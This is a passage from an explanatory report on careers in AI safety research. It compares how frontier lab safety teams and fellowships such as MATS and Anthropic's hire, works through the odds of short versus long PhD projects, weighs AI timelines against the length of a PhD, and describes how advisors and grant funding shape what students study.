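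The note helps because the team wants people who believe that AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity's existence, and it finds this hard to judge from a CV. Someone with three robustness papers may be worried about AI catastrophes or may simply have liked the problem. Applicants who haven't worked on such risks therefore need to explain in the note why they want to start. This preference could exclude a student who does excellent robustness research but doubts that AGI is near. Two sincere-sounding paragraphs are also fairly easy to write, so a history of safety projects is probably more convincing than the note alone.

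Coding interviews test a candidate's own programming ability, which a paper with six authors can't show because readers don't know who wrote the code. Anthropic has technical candidates write code live and lets them look things up. Google DeepMind's safety team also allows unlimited use of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs, and it expects most candidates who choose not to use them to fail. When an agent is available, writing a correct program from memory matters less than breaking a problem into sensible steps and noticing when the agent gets one wrong, so students should focus their practice on those two skills.

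Applicants to Anthropic's fellowship for new safety researchers also have a research discussion. An interviewer might ask a student who had done the interpretability study described earlier why they needed to delete a random pattern as well, and what they would have concluded if that had worked equally well. Some authors Nihar Shah questioned about their journal submissions would fail a discussion like this. The discussion can help an honest student whose best project produced no result and therefore no paper, because the interviewer can ask how the student found out the idea was wrong.

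Anthropic checks references for the fellowship too. A referee can explain who had the idea for a paper, who ran the experiments and how the student reacted to criticism. For most PhD students the obvious referee is their advisor, so they have a reason to choose projects their advisor respects even if an employer ignores publications.

Employers would probably learn the most from a work trial, in which a candidate does the job for a few days or weeks before the hiring decision. A trial would show what the person does when an experiment fails for no obvious reason, which rarely comes up in an interview. Google DeepMind's team doesn't list a trial among its hiring steps, and Anthropic's careers page doesn't mention one. Anthropic also doesn't offer internships, which many technology companies use to try out PhD students over a summer. Fellowships partly fill this gap.

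### Fellowships that lead to jobs

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a non-profit program that matches about 120 fellows at a time with about 100 mentors, many of them from frontier labs. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, people from outside the company spend four months on a safety project under an Anthropic researcher. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship is newer, and its 2026 program began in September.

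| Program | Length | Pay | Computing budget | Output | Reported placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | Up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks | Over 215 publications in four years | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency or security |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week in the US for the mid-2026 groups | About $15,000 a month | Over 65% of fellows have published | Over 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic |
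| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027 | Monthly stipend | Compute support, including API credits | A paper, benchmark, dataset or similar | None yet |

The Anthropic stipend totals about $67,000 over four months. The fellowship is full-time, so a PhD student would have to take leave or wait until after graduation. Applicants also need their own permission to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, because Anthropic can't sponsor visas for fellows. This is a serious obstacle for international students. MATS covers a visa for fellows who need one.

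MATS is somewhat easier to fit around a thesis. Its autumn 2026 session lasted ten weeks and paid $5,000 a month, and the program now runs three sessions a year. OpenAI's fellows can work remotely or in Berkeley, but Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* that they get no access to the company's internal systems. They can test OpenAI's models from outside, much as a university researcher would, but with more money and a mentor.

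These three programs are difficult to get into, though their recent admission rates are hard to find. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, 461 people applied to MATS for summer 2023 and 15% got into its training phase. Competition has probably increased since then, as many safety fellowships now admit fewer than 3% of applicants. Mentors' research groups used to select MATS fellows separately. In summer 2026 the program introduced a central review of applications, so earlier fellows' advice on getting in may be out of date.

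Some fellows finish without a paper. MATS counted about 160 papers when it had supported more than 500 researchers, or roughly one for every three people, although several fellows may share a paper. Anthropic told applicants to the mid-2026 groups of its Fellows Program that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer. The later figures in the table are lower, but they count only published work and people who joined, and recent fellows have had less time to publish. It is therefore unclear whether results got worse as the program grew to more than 200 people.

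MATS's placement rate also fell, from 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 to 75% of those who graduated before 2026. The second group includes people who had only just finished, and MATS described the field slightly differently each time. These are the organizers' own figures. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, the only detailed look at alumni careers, is an unsigned analysis of a 2025 survey. It warns that its 123 respondents chose to take part and were mostly engaged or successful alumni.

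Placement rates also don't measure how much a program helped. More than 35% of Anthropic's fellows joined the company, while an ICLR acceptance raised a student's chance of joining a top firm by about 6 percentage points. The two figures aren't comparable, because only the ICLR estimate has a comparison group of similar people. Anthropic chose its fellows from a large group of applicants, partly for qualities it also looks for in employees, so they were already more likely than other applicants to be hired before the program began (a selection effect). If 25% of the fellows would have joined Anthropic anyway, the program's effect would be about 10 points.

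Anthropic's fellowship gives the company information about people that it would otherwise lack. Its researchers watch each fellow work for four months, which resembles a long work trial, and someone who arrived with no publications can do well in it. Anthropic tells applicants that strong performance may indicate that a fellow would fit in at the company, but it doesn't promise anyone a job.

### How much papers still count

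Anthropic tells fellowship applicants that they don't need a PhD, published papers or earlier machine learning experience. This and the job advertisements are reasonable evidence that a student can join a safety team without a paper at a top conference, though papers may still help an applicant.

A lab may receive hundreds of applications from people who meet every requirement in its advertisement. Anthropic counts experience of writing papers in an applicant's favor when hiring for Alignment Science, so if two applicants write equally good code, a first-author paper on jailbreaks could decide which of them gets an interview. A student without a paper needs something else that a recruiter can assess quickly, such as a software tool that other researchers use.

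The same thing may happen earlier, in fellowship admissions. A program can sincerely tell applicants that they don't need papers and still admit mostly people who have them, because papers are an easy way to demonstrate research ability. Data on what fellows had published before they entered would settle this, but none of the three programs appears to have released any. Fellows also write papers during the programs, so one who later joins a lab may have had no publications on entry and one or two by the time of the job offer. That hire could count as evidence for or against the need for papers, depending on which date is used.

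There is very little data on whom safety teams have hired. The only relevant figures published by a frontier lab are two from Anthropic, each roughly half, and they concern degrees and experience. To test properly whether papers help, labs could use their own records to take everyone who applied to a safety team in one year, match applicants with similar coding and interview results, and compare the offers made to those with and without papers.

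Papers probably help less in getting hired by these safety teams than in academic hiring, and their value probably falls quickly after the first one or two. One good first-author paper shows that a student can finish a research project. A fourth adds little evidence of that, and doesn't show whether the student can work in a large codebase or cares about the risks. The student might do better to spend the months a fourth paper would take on a well-made open-source tool or a fellowship. Students who want research scientist jobs, especially at Google DeepMind, have a stronger reason to keep publishing.

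### What safety teams find hard to hire

Safety organizations have many junior applicants and too few experienced researchers to supervise them, so they are choosier about beginners. Anyone who needs a lot of guidance takes up those researchers' time. Coding agents also make it harder for beginners to get hired by doing some of the simpler tasks that a lab might once have given them.

The shortage affects what the labs ask for. OpenAI wants people for Alignment Science who "do not need close day-to-day handholding". Google DeepMind's team looks for self-starters who can make decisions under deep uncertainty. Labs also want people with information security skills, because they have to protect their models from theft and test whether those models can break into other systems. A student working on jailbreaks or attacks on AI agents could move toward security work without leaving machine learning.

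People who can manage other researchers are particularly hard to find. PhD students get some practice by supervising undergraduates or leading projects with several coauthors, though a publication list shows little of that project leadership beyond the order of names. MATS and the Anthropic fellowship provide mentors, and Anthropic's fellows also choose from projects the mentors have proposed. These programs are a good way to learn how safety research works, but they offer less practice in choosing a problem and pursuing it for years with little help. A PhD can provide that practice if the student has enough control over the topic and the problem still matters when the thesis is finished.

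## How the length of a PhD affects which safety problems students attempt

A US computing PhD typically takes 5.7 years. Courses, exams, teaching and writing the thesis take up perhaps a third of that, which leaves roughly 48 months for research. Students have to divide those months among several projects before they know which will work, and the hardest safety problems tend to take the longest.

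### Eight short projects or four long ones

Suppose a student wants to publish three first-author papers at top conferences in the 48 months before applying for jobs, and each project, short or long, has a 50% chance of producing one. The student could do eight six-month projects, such as jailbreak benchmarks, or four twelve-month projects, such as interpretability studies that cover many models.

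A student who needs at least three successful projects has an 86% chance of reaching that target with eight attempts and a 31% chance with four. Eight projects can turn out in 2⁸ = 256 equally likely ways. One of these has no successes, eight have exactly one and 28 have exactly two, which leaves 219 with at least three. Four projects can turn out in 16 equally likely ways, five of which have at least three successes.

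| Plan for 48 months | Average number of papers | At least one | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight short projects | 4 | over 99% | 96% | 86% |
| Two long and four short projects | 3 | 98% | 89% | 66% |
| Four long projects | 2 | 94% | 69% | 31% |

Four long projects produce two papers on average, so a student needs good luck to get three. To reach the target as often as with the short projects, the student would need each long project to succeed with a probability *p* for which 4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴ = 0.86. The solution is about 82%, and few projects on hard problems are that likely to succeed.

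If the employer asks for only one paper, the difference between the two plans shrinks from 54 percentage points to 6. A student who hopes to join a frontier lab's safety team, which may not require any papers, can therefore take more risk than one who believes a professorship requires five. The hiring threshold matters less when every project is unlikely to succeed. If each had a 25% chance of success, the student would get at least one paper 90% of the time with short projects and 68% of the time with long ones.

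The example leaves out the quality of the papers. Long projects produce half as many papers, so each has to be worth twice as much on average to make up the difference. A solution to a hard problem could easily be worth that much, but other researchers may take years to recognize its value, and the student will be applying for jobs before then.

It also leaves out co-authors, who can continue a long project while the student works on something else. They help less with reaching the target, since a paper usually has only one first author.

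The calculation also leaves out learning. Students get better at choosing and running projects, and they can often tell that one is failing before the end. Suppose the student can recognize a failing long project after six months and drop it. Three successes take 36 months, which leaves time for two failures of six months each, so the student needs at least three successes in five attempts. The chance of that is 50%, up from 31%. A hard safety problem is therefore much less risky to attempt if an early experiment can show that the approach won't work.

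A student can also start with short projects and switch to an ambitious one later. They have a 66% chance of having three papers after 36 months, and if they do, they can spend the last year on something difficult without endangering the target. This is the safest way to fit in an ambitious problem, but it means waiting three years to start it.

### Months of work without a paper

The closest field evidence comes from AI for social impact, where researchers build systems for groups such as homeless people, subsistence farmers or patients in poor areas. For *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2026), Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the field, most of them at universities, between March and August 2025. They asked about projects that had failed to reach users as well as those that had succeeded.

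One interviewee said that a PhD student might spend months on engineering to get a system into use, "with no clear roadmap to getting a paper", while peers publish three papers a year. The interviewee called this "a true blocking factor". Such engineering rarely counts as new research, even when the system depends on it.

Some delays came from problems with outside partners, not from engineering. One team waited a year and a half for a hospital contact who had stopped answering emails, then found another hospital and applied for a grant within three months. Another team spent about half a year working out what data its partner had, and later learned that the partner had never collected the data the project needed. In the terms of the example above, these were long projects whose teams discovered the failure late.

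Researchers also reshaped their work to get it published. One interviewee described having to "smuggle" fieldwork into a paper about a new method as an application, and putting a lot of effort into technical improvements that weren't very useful. One of the paper's authors had added trivial theorems to satisfy traditionally minded reviewers. A safety-minded student who adds an unnecessary experiment to a conceptual analysis of deception is doing much the same thing.

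The interviews can't show how often this happens. Majumdar and colleagues recruited people through published papers and citation networks, so they mostly heard from researchers who had stayed in the field and published, and missed students who gave up or who never started because they foresaw the problem. They also had no comparison group of students working on ordinary machine learning projects.

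The findings apply best to safety projects that depend on an outside organization. A student testing whether a monitoring system catches misbehaving AI agents inside a company needs the company's permission, its data and some of its employees' time. Most of the safety work that students publish needs none of these, because they can run a jailbreak benchmark or an interpretability study on models anyone can download, and conceptual analysis doesn't need a partner either.

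Spending months on engineering is also less of a loss for students who want to join a lab's safety team, since those teams hire for engineering skill. For students who want an academic job, it may help more to have master's students and undergraduates build the software while PhD students do the core research, as some interviewees did. Several conferences, including NeurIPS, have also opened special tracks for social impact work, and reviewers for such tracks have begun to accept less technical novelty if the work is practically useful.

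### Students who expect transformative AI soon

Some safety-minded students worry about the length of a PhD because they expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, within a few years. A student who applies in December 2026 would start in September 2027 and, at the median pace, finish in mid-2033. If the most important decisions about AI come before then, the student may graduate too late to help with them.

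Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, described three possible timelines for AI in a podcast recorded in May 2026. AI that can do AI research by itself could arrive within a couple of years, with more general AI following by about 2030. It could arrive in the early 2030s if computing power grows more slowly. Or progress could stall for decades. Todd reported that some forecasters with good track records gave a 10% chance of automated AI research in 2026, and that Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028.

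Todd thinks younger people should generally plan for the middle date, while established people can concentrate on the early one. An extra person's work would matter more if the date were early, because the world would be less prepared and fewer people would have taken up the problem. But Todd points out that someone just starting college can do very little by 2029, and that a person with ten years of experience might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. The best year for a student to aim for is therefore somewhat later than the earliest plausible one.

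Whether a PhD is worth the time depends on when transformative AI is likely to arrive. As a rough example, suppose a student thinks it is equally likely to arrive after 2, 8 or 30 years, and that safety work is useless afterwards. Taking a safety job now would give an average of 13.3 useful years. A six-year PhD followed by the same job would leave 0, 2 or 24 years, an average of 8.7. The PhD is then worth doing only if it makes each later year at least about 1.5 times as valuable.

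If the student rules out the 30-year case, the averages fall to five years and one year, and the PhD has to make the later work five times as valuable. But PhD students also do research during the degree. If a year of that research is worth half a year in the job, the later work has to be only about 1.3 times as valuable with the 30-year case, and three times without it. All these figures assume the student could get the safety job today, which most applicants can't do.

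Short timelines also affect which problems students choose if they do enroll. Someone who expects the world to look very different by 2030 has a reason to test current models and not save the hard problem for the last year, but less reason to collect papers for a job market in 2033. These two effects could cancel out for a twelve-month project that would be useful soon but might not be published.

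Evidence that students act on such forecasts is anecdotal. In *How should my timelines influence my career choice?*, a master's student in Amsterdam estimated about a 50% chance of human-level AI within 15 years. This led the student to consider engineering instead of a planned safety PhD, even though a five-year degree would have left ten of those years after graduation.

### The case for and against starting a PhD

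Two forum posts set out most of the arguments for and against doing a PhD. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, from late 2024, is mainly for people who have finished a short research program such as MATS and have no firm plans. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is by someone who started a safety PhD in Germany and quit. Neither uses systematic data, and both acknowledge that the right choice depends on the person and the program.

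The main argument for a PhD is that it teaches research taste, the ability to come up with ideas and tell which are worth pursuing. Students have years to try their own ideas and see them fail. A good advisor speeds this up by spotting in one meeting a flaw that would have taken the student six months to find. The former German student agrees about research taste but argues that feedback in a PhD is often poor. Students may see their supervisor once a week, the supervisor may not be an expert in their subject, and a project can run for a year before anyone outside judges it. Companies usually provide more frequent feedback. Which view holds for a given student depends largely on the advisor.

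Even a good machine learning advisor may teach students to predict which experiments will work but not to judge whether the results would make AI less dangerous. Those students need to learn this elsewhere, for instance by spending part of their time working with safety researchers.

Critics of the PhD also say that academics are too far from the problems that matter. Researchers at industry labs hear about new safety failures quickly and can put solutions into use themselves, while the former student thinks most academic papers have no effect outside academia. Defenders reply that fundamental research supplies ideas others may need years later, so it shouldn't be judged by its immediate use. This reply is much weaker for a student who expects transformative AI within three years.

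Computing power restricts the choice of topic more directly. Universities can't afford to train frontier models and lack access to the internals of the most advanced ones. The former student called this "a medium-sized deal". Academics can show that an idea works on a model with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and hope that a lab tries it on a larger one. They can still work on interpretability, benchmarks, attacks on models and theory, and can do small amounts of extra training. But the former student regularly dropped ideas that seemed to need too much computing power. A PhD therefore favors safety problems that show up in small models or can be studied by sending questions to large ones.

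*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* says that PhD students can often work on almost anything they like, while an employer sets the direction of its employees' work. This isn't true of every PhD position, since a professor may hire a student for one particular project. Applicants can ask the professor's current students how much freedom they have.

Whether a safety researcher needs a PhD depends on the employer. According to *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, the people leading interpretability research at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. Government agencies rely more on formal qualifications, partly because they find it harder to judge technical ability directly. A professorship almost always requires a PhD, so students who want to run a university safety lab need one even if they have short AI timelines.

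The strongest practical argument for a PhD may be that the alternative is often something worse than a job at a frontier lab. Applicants whom safety teams reject may have to rely on short, unpredictable grants for independent research. A PhD provides collaborators, some computing power and several years of funding, and it can provide a visa for people from abroad. It may also benefit the field. If a safety organization rejects one applicant, it will probably hire another who cares about safety, whereas a safety-minded PhD student may take a place that would have gone to someone with no interest in the subject.

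However, the former student found the PhD isolating and bad for their mental health, and argues that this is common and makes people less productive. Independent researchers may be no better off, since they often lack both colleagues and a supervisor.

### Starting without promising to finish

People can apply before settling all of this. Applying takes a few days to a few weeks, and each application costs around $80. Courses begin most of a year after the deadlines, so applicants can see how AI and their own job prospects develop before deciding.

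Students can also leave a PhD before finishing. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin it is "completely false" that students must finish one. Nanda advises treating the PhD as a place to learn and leaving when something better comes along.

Leaving a PhD early is harder than it sounds. It may upset the advisor and make them less willing to take on other students interested in safety. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* mentions students who ought to quit but stay, partly because quitting feels like failure. Before starting the PhD, its author planned to reconsider it at a set time, and says this made leaving easier. Students without such a plan may overestimate how free they will be to leave.

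A student who seriously expects to leave after two years also has reason to prefer short projects, unless the new employer would be just as impressed by an unfinished piece of hard research. If each project has a 50% chance of producing a paper, four six-month projects will produce at least one 94% of the time, compared with 75% for two twelve-month projects.

### The pay given up by staying

Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) puts a typical stipend at about $40,000 a year for up to seven years. Anthropic's lowest advertised salary for its Alignment Science team is $350,000. A student who could get that job with two years of the PhD left would give up about $620,000 in pre-tax pay by staying, excluding equity. A hard problem that delayed graduation by another year would cost $310,000 more.

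That is a lot of money to give up for a long project, but only students who could get such an offer now would be giving it up. Far larger sums have been reported, but only for a few people. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes "a small group of researchers" who can command extraordinary pay, many of them already well known.

Money also pulls students away from safety. Fortune reports that quantitative research jobs at hedge funds can pay new PhDs more than $1 million a year. Students who turn down such jobs to join a safety team are already giving up income, so they may care less than others about the gap between a stipend and a lab salary. Pay isn't necessarily the main attraction, either. Yao (2025) writes in *My infant year as an AI researcher* that the main reason for leaving a physics postdoc at Berkeley for Anthropic was to find a field with more opportunities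 for young people.

### Students who left for labs

*Attention and money is all you need* recounts that in 2013 Geoffrey Hinton, then a professor in Toronto, sold a startup to Google and joined the company with two graduate students. More recently, some people have moved directly into safety teams.

Trenton Bricken began a PhD in systems biology at Harvard in 2020 and studied how machine learning resembles the brain. In February 2023, according to *Trenton Bricken CV*, Bricken was a third-year student with a US National Science Foundation fellowship that covered three years of research. By October 2023, Bricken was a main author on an Anthropic interpretability paper. On a personal website, Bricken described the PhD as paused "for the forseeable future" and listed three first-author papers at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML.

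According to MATS's *Trenton Bricken*, Bricken has since completed the paused Harvard doctorate, with a thesis on sparse representations in biological and artificial neural networks, and now works on Anthropic's Alignment Science team. A sparse representation describes each input using only a few active elements, and Bricken's early work at Anthropic used the same idea to separate the concepts inside a language model. Although the PhD topic was not presented as safety research, it prepared Bricken well for that work.

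Josh Engels also moved from a PhD program to a safety team. Engels worked on interpretability in Max Tegmark's research group and is now on Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team, according to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*. The profile doesn't date the move or mention a completed degree, so Engels may have left early or taken a first job after graduating.

Nanda skipped the PhD and was leading a team at 26. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda joked that the main reason was "not wasting five years of my life in a PhD", but also gave much of the credit to luck and to joining interpretability when very few people worked on it. Someone starting in 2026 enters a much more crowded field.

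These are success stories. People who left a PhD and then failed to find safety work are much less likely to have a public profile. Bricken's case was also unusually favorable, with three top conference papers, a job lined up and a university that allowed a return. The fellowship was also Bricken's own. When a student paid from an advisor's grant leaves, the advisor loses the person doing the work the grant pays for.

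## Who decides the topic: advisors and research grants

An advisor can influence a student's topic before the PhD begins, because in many computer science departments individual professors decide whom to admit to their own research groups. According to the National Academies, a professor will agree to advise an applicant if funding is available and the applicant's preparation and interests are a good match. A strong applicant who wants to study how training could produce a deceptive model may get no offer because nobody in the department works on anything similar.

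The University of Washington's computer science school received 2,650 applications for autumn 2023. PhD students and postdocs screened them first. Professors in about 15 research areas then reviewed the promising ones in small groups and interviewed a short list. An applicant reached the final committee only if the whole group approved and at least one professor was willing to argue for them. The school made 179 offers, or about one for every 15 applications. A professor who liked an unusual safety proposal would also have had to persuade colleagues in the same area.

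Competition has grown since then. Doctoral applications to the departments that CRA tracks rose from about 19,900 in 2022 to 35,500 in 2025, though some of the increase may come from people applying to more places. New computer science doctoral enrollments fell by 15% in 2025, according to CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025*. Applicants therefore have good reason to tie their stated interests to a topic that a particular professor already studies, and the professor may then expect them to work on that topic.

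### What an advisor controls during the PhD

Once a student enrolls, the advisor approves each project and can make some far easier than others. A jailbreak benchmark requires thousands of paid requests to commercial models, and an interpretability study needs GPUs to run a model and record its activations. The advisor normally pays for both. A conceptual analysis of deception costs almost nothing, but the student still needs the advisor to accept it as a thesis chapter and to notice flaws in the argument.

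Advisors also influence who works together. If an older student has already built software for attacking models, the advisor can ask that student to help a newcomer with the benchmark, which may save months. But there may be nobody in the group who can help with the deception analysis.

Advisors also influence the job search through recommendation letters. A professor who knows robustness well can explain to a hiring committee why a robustness result was hard to get. The same professor might happily supervise a conceptual paper on deception but have little to say about how good it is, which would make the letter weaker.

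### Where the advisor's interests and the student's diverge

Professors need papers and grants to advance their careers, and placing graduates in good jobs helps them recruit new students. A student's first-author paper also counts as a publication for the advisor, who is usually listed last. Advisors and safety-minded students therefore often want the same projects. For example, an advisor who expects a jailbreak benchmark to get into NeurIPS has good reason to support a student who wants to build it.

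Advisors and students can differ in their attitudes to risk. Suppose an ambitious project has a 25% chance of producing a paper. An advisor with eight students, each on one such project, has a 90% chance of getting at least one paper. With two students, the chance is 44%. Each student still has only a 25% chance. A senior professor with a large group therefore risks little by encouraging ambitious projects that are bad bets for the individual students, while a new professor with two students and a tenure review approaching may want safer ones.

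Consistent with this reasoning, *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026) reports that students of early-career advisors published more, collaborated more closely with their advisors and were more likely to become professors. Students of mid- and late-career advisors inherited more useful networks, and seemed to do better at producing disruptive research, which changes the direction of a field, and at getting professorships at top institutions. These are associations, which could arise because students who want to attempt something unusual seek out established professors.

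Advisors and students also disagree about the student's time. A student may want to spend a summer on an open-source tool, or twelve weeks at MATS, when the advisor needs experiments for a grant report. A student who leaves for a lab after three years leaves at about the time the advisor's training has begun to produce results.

### How departments' attitudes to safety changed

Some professors used to object to AI safety as a subject. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Such an advisor could have turned down a student's safety project even if it was technically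 sound.

Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says academia has no shortage of students. As the idea of transformative AI has become more mainstream, computer science departments have taken more interest in safety research. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years.

There is no survey of departments, and the impressions of Krueger and Saphra, who both work in or close to the field, can't replace one. Interest in safety may also be concentrated in a few subjects. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that demand for advisors had pushed some academics who study language processing into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the procedures a model has learned. "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients," they wrote. A professor who takes up a subject for those reasons may supervise the experiments well but have no opinion on whether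 the results would make AI less dangerous.

For someone applying in 2026, competition to work with the same few safety researchers may be a bigger obstacle than a professor's scorn for the topic.

### How closely advisors supervise

Advisors can have a lot of power over a student's topic while spending little time on it. *Charting the STEM PhD student landscape* (Powell, 2025) reports a *Nature* survey of 3,785 PhD students worldwide, including 568 in the United States. Of the US students, 48% spent less than an hour a week with their supervisor. A student who got 45 minutes a week would have about 150 hours with their supervisor over four years of research. Among students who got less than an hour a week, 65% were satisfied with the relationship, compared with 83% of those who got more.

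Even so, 85% of the US students were satisfied with their independence and flexibility. When asked about their worries, 39% named a lack of funding and 24% named the pressure to publish, which worried 41% worldwide.

The survey covers all STEM fields and gives no separate figures for computing. It also measured satisfaction, which is weak evidence of who chose the topic. A student who was assigned a robustness project may be very satisfied with the freedom to design the experiments.

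Among the US students, 74% said their supervisor was open to them leaving academia, but only 38% said the supervisor had useful advice about jobs outside it. An advisor may support a student's plan to join a safety team at a frontier lab without knowing what the team looks for in applicants.

Some computer scientists work fairly independently as students. *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022) sorted researchers into three groups by how independent they were of their advisors. The most independent group had published 49% of their PhD papers with their advisors, compared with 61% in the middle group and 69% in the least independent. The most independent group published about as many papers during the PhD as the least independent, roughly four per researcher.

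*The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measured how far mentees moved from their mentors' subjects, using more than 500,000 mentor-mentee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. It grouped each pair's papers into topics according to which ones later authors cited together, then calculated the share of the mentee's topics that the mentor had never published on. A mentee who worked on two of the mentor's topics and two new ones would score one half.

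The mentees with the greatest long-term impact had moved a moderate distance from their mentors' subjects. Those who stayed very close or went very far did worse. The most successful often began with one of their mentor's secondary subjects and developed their own direction from there.

The study included only scientists with at least 20 papers, so it misses students who tried something new and dropped out. It measured impact by citations, which may have little to do with whether a safety result prevents harm. But the pattern suggests that a student who wants to work on safety could look for a professor with one or two safety papers on the side and start there.

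### How a grant ties a student to a topic

Often the advisor isn't free to choose either. To get a grant, a professor writes a proposal that sets out research questions, methods and a budget, which usually includes pay for one or more students. If an agency or company funds it, the professor owes results on those questions and will need them when applying for the next grant. The professor hires a student to help produce them. If the student changes topic, the professor has to find someone else to do that work and other money to pay the student.

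Suppose a three-year grant pays a student to make image classifiers robust to tampered inputs. A jailbreak is also a tampered input, so the professor could probably present a jailbreak benchmark to the funder as an extension of the project. An interpretability study might fit if it examined how tampering changes a model's activations. An analysis of deception would have no plausible connection to the grant, even if its argument were good.

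How far a student can stray from the grant's topic depends on the funder. The National Academies say that students paid from National Science Foundation (NSF) grants generally have more flexibility. The Department of Energy and the Department of Defense can be quite specific about the research, and may expect visits, demonstrations and quarterly reports. An advisor who needs an image classifier to work on a military drone by the next demonstration will see even a jailbreak benchmark as a distraction.

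CRA's *Graduate Support* gives recent figures for doctoral students in computing departments in the United States and Canada. "Outside funds" means money that doesn't come from the university itself.

| Type of support, 2025 survey | Students | Share of all supported students | Share paid from outside funds | Median nine-month stipend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistantship | 9,631 | 51.5% | 60% | $27,450 |
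| Teaching assistantship | 7,722 | 41.3% | 1% | $26,496 |
| Full fellowship | 1,211 | 6.5% | 34% | $34,000 |
| Computer systems support | 130 | 0.7% | 12% | $20,646 |

Teaching is much more common in the CRA figures than in the NCSES figures given earlier, where only 15.9% of graduates named it as their main support. CRA counts everyone supported in a given year, including new students who teach before joining a project, while NCSES surveys people who have finished. Most students receive more than one kind of support during their studies. According to NCSES, 85.1% of 2024 computing graduates had held a research assistantship at some point, 77.0% had taught, and 57.0% had received a fellowship or scholarship.

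Students whose assistantships come from outside grants probably face the strictest topic lock-in. According to CRA, they make up 31% of supported students in a given year. Another 21% have research assistantships funded by the university, for example from the money it gives a new professor to start a group. Those students still depend on their advisor, but the advisor hasn't promised an outside funder particular results.

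A teaching assistantship leaves the topic open but takes up time. If a student works 50 hours a week and spends 20 of them teaching, an interpretability study that would take 12 months of full-time research takes 20 months. The student also still needs an advisor who will supervise the topic. Teaching is most useful early in the PhD. According to Colorado State University's *Financial Support for Graduate Students*, most funded students in its computer science department begin by teaching or looking after computer systems, partly so that they can find a research topic that interests them. Professors then choose their own research assistants.

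A portable fellowship offers the most freedom, but few students have one. Full fellowships paid from outside funds support only 2.2% of the students CRA counted. A university's own fellowship may let a student change advisor but not university. Some company fellowships are limited to particular research areas, and some government fellowships require work at a national laboratory. Fellowships support 17% of students at private universities but under 4% at public ones.

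### Recent cuts in US federal funding

The best-known portable award is NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship, which pays for three years of study in any STEM field. NSF cut the number of awards from about 2,500 a year to 1,500 in 2025, a 40% reduction based on the National Academies' figures, although the Academies describe it as a quarter. Computing students received 207 of the 2025 awards, compared with 150 to 180 in earlier years. That is still very few for a field in which more than 2,000 people finish a doctorate each year, and international students aren't eligible.

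Research grants have also become less certain. The Brennan Center's *The Cost of the Trump Administration's Attacks on Research Funding* (2026) reports that NSF had awarded new grants very slowly since the fiscal year began in October 2025. In late April 2026, the administration removed every member of the board that oversees the agency.

Grant cuts could give students more or less freedom to choose their topics. A professor whose grant ends without a replacement may move a student to teaching pay, which would free the student to change subject but slow their research. The professor may instead put the student on whichever project still has money. Cuts also make it harder to change advisor, because fewer professors can afford another student. If federal money shrinks while money from safety funders doesn't, some professors will have a new reason to take an interest in safety. Transformer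 reports that federal agencies already had limited interest in alignment research.

### The price of changing a scientist's direction

Funders often assume that researchers will change topics to get funding. Myers tested this in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) with data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research. Most NIH grants go to projects that scientists propose themselves, but the agency also sets aside money for narrow topics it wants studied, such as treatments for opioid abuse.

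Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winning a targeted grant made scientists publish more, and their publications were closer to the topic NIH requested. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), a summary of the study for general readers, Myers adds that both effects faded after four to five years.

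Myers estimated the cost of changing research direction by looking at which competitions scientists chose to enter, each offering roughly $2 million to $3 million. If a scientist enters one close to their existing work but skips an equally generous one further away, that choice gives some indication of how costly the change would be. Myers found that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30%, measured by comparing a new project with their earlier work. That is more than any common type of NIH grant provides.

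These scientists ran biomedical laboratories with specialized equipment and staff, so the dollar figure doesn't apply to a machine learning PhD. Someone who moves from image classifiers to language models can keep the same programming tools and often the same hardware. A first-year student also has much less work to abandon than a professor. By the fourth year, the student has papers, software and half a thesis on the old subject, and would lose far more by switching.

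The result is more useful for predicting how advisors will behave. A professor who works on robust image classifiers should be much easier to persuade to study jailbreaks than one who designs databases, even if both find safety interesting. The result also suggests that a professor who moves into safety for a single grant may not stay long. Targeted funding may still be worth the expense of redirecting scientists, because Myers found that those who pursued it tended to be more productive.

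Myers knew of no grant just for letting scientists change their laboratory's focus. Funders almost always pay for research and expect papers in return. A researcher who wants to spend six months learning a new field has to use money meant for something else.

### What changes when a student has a fellowship

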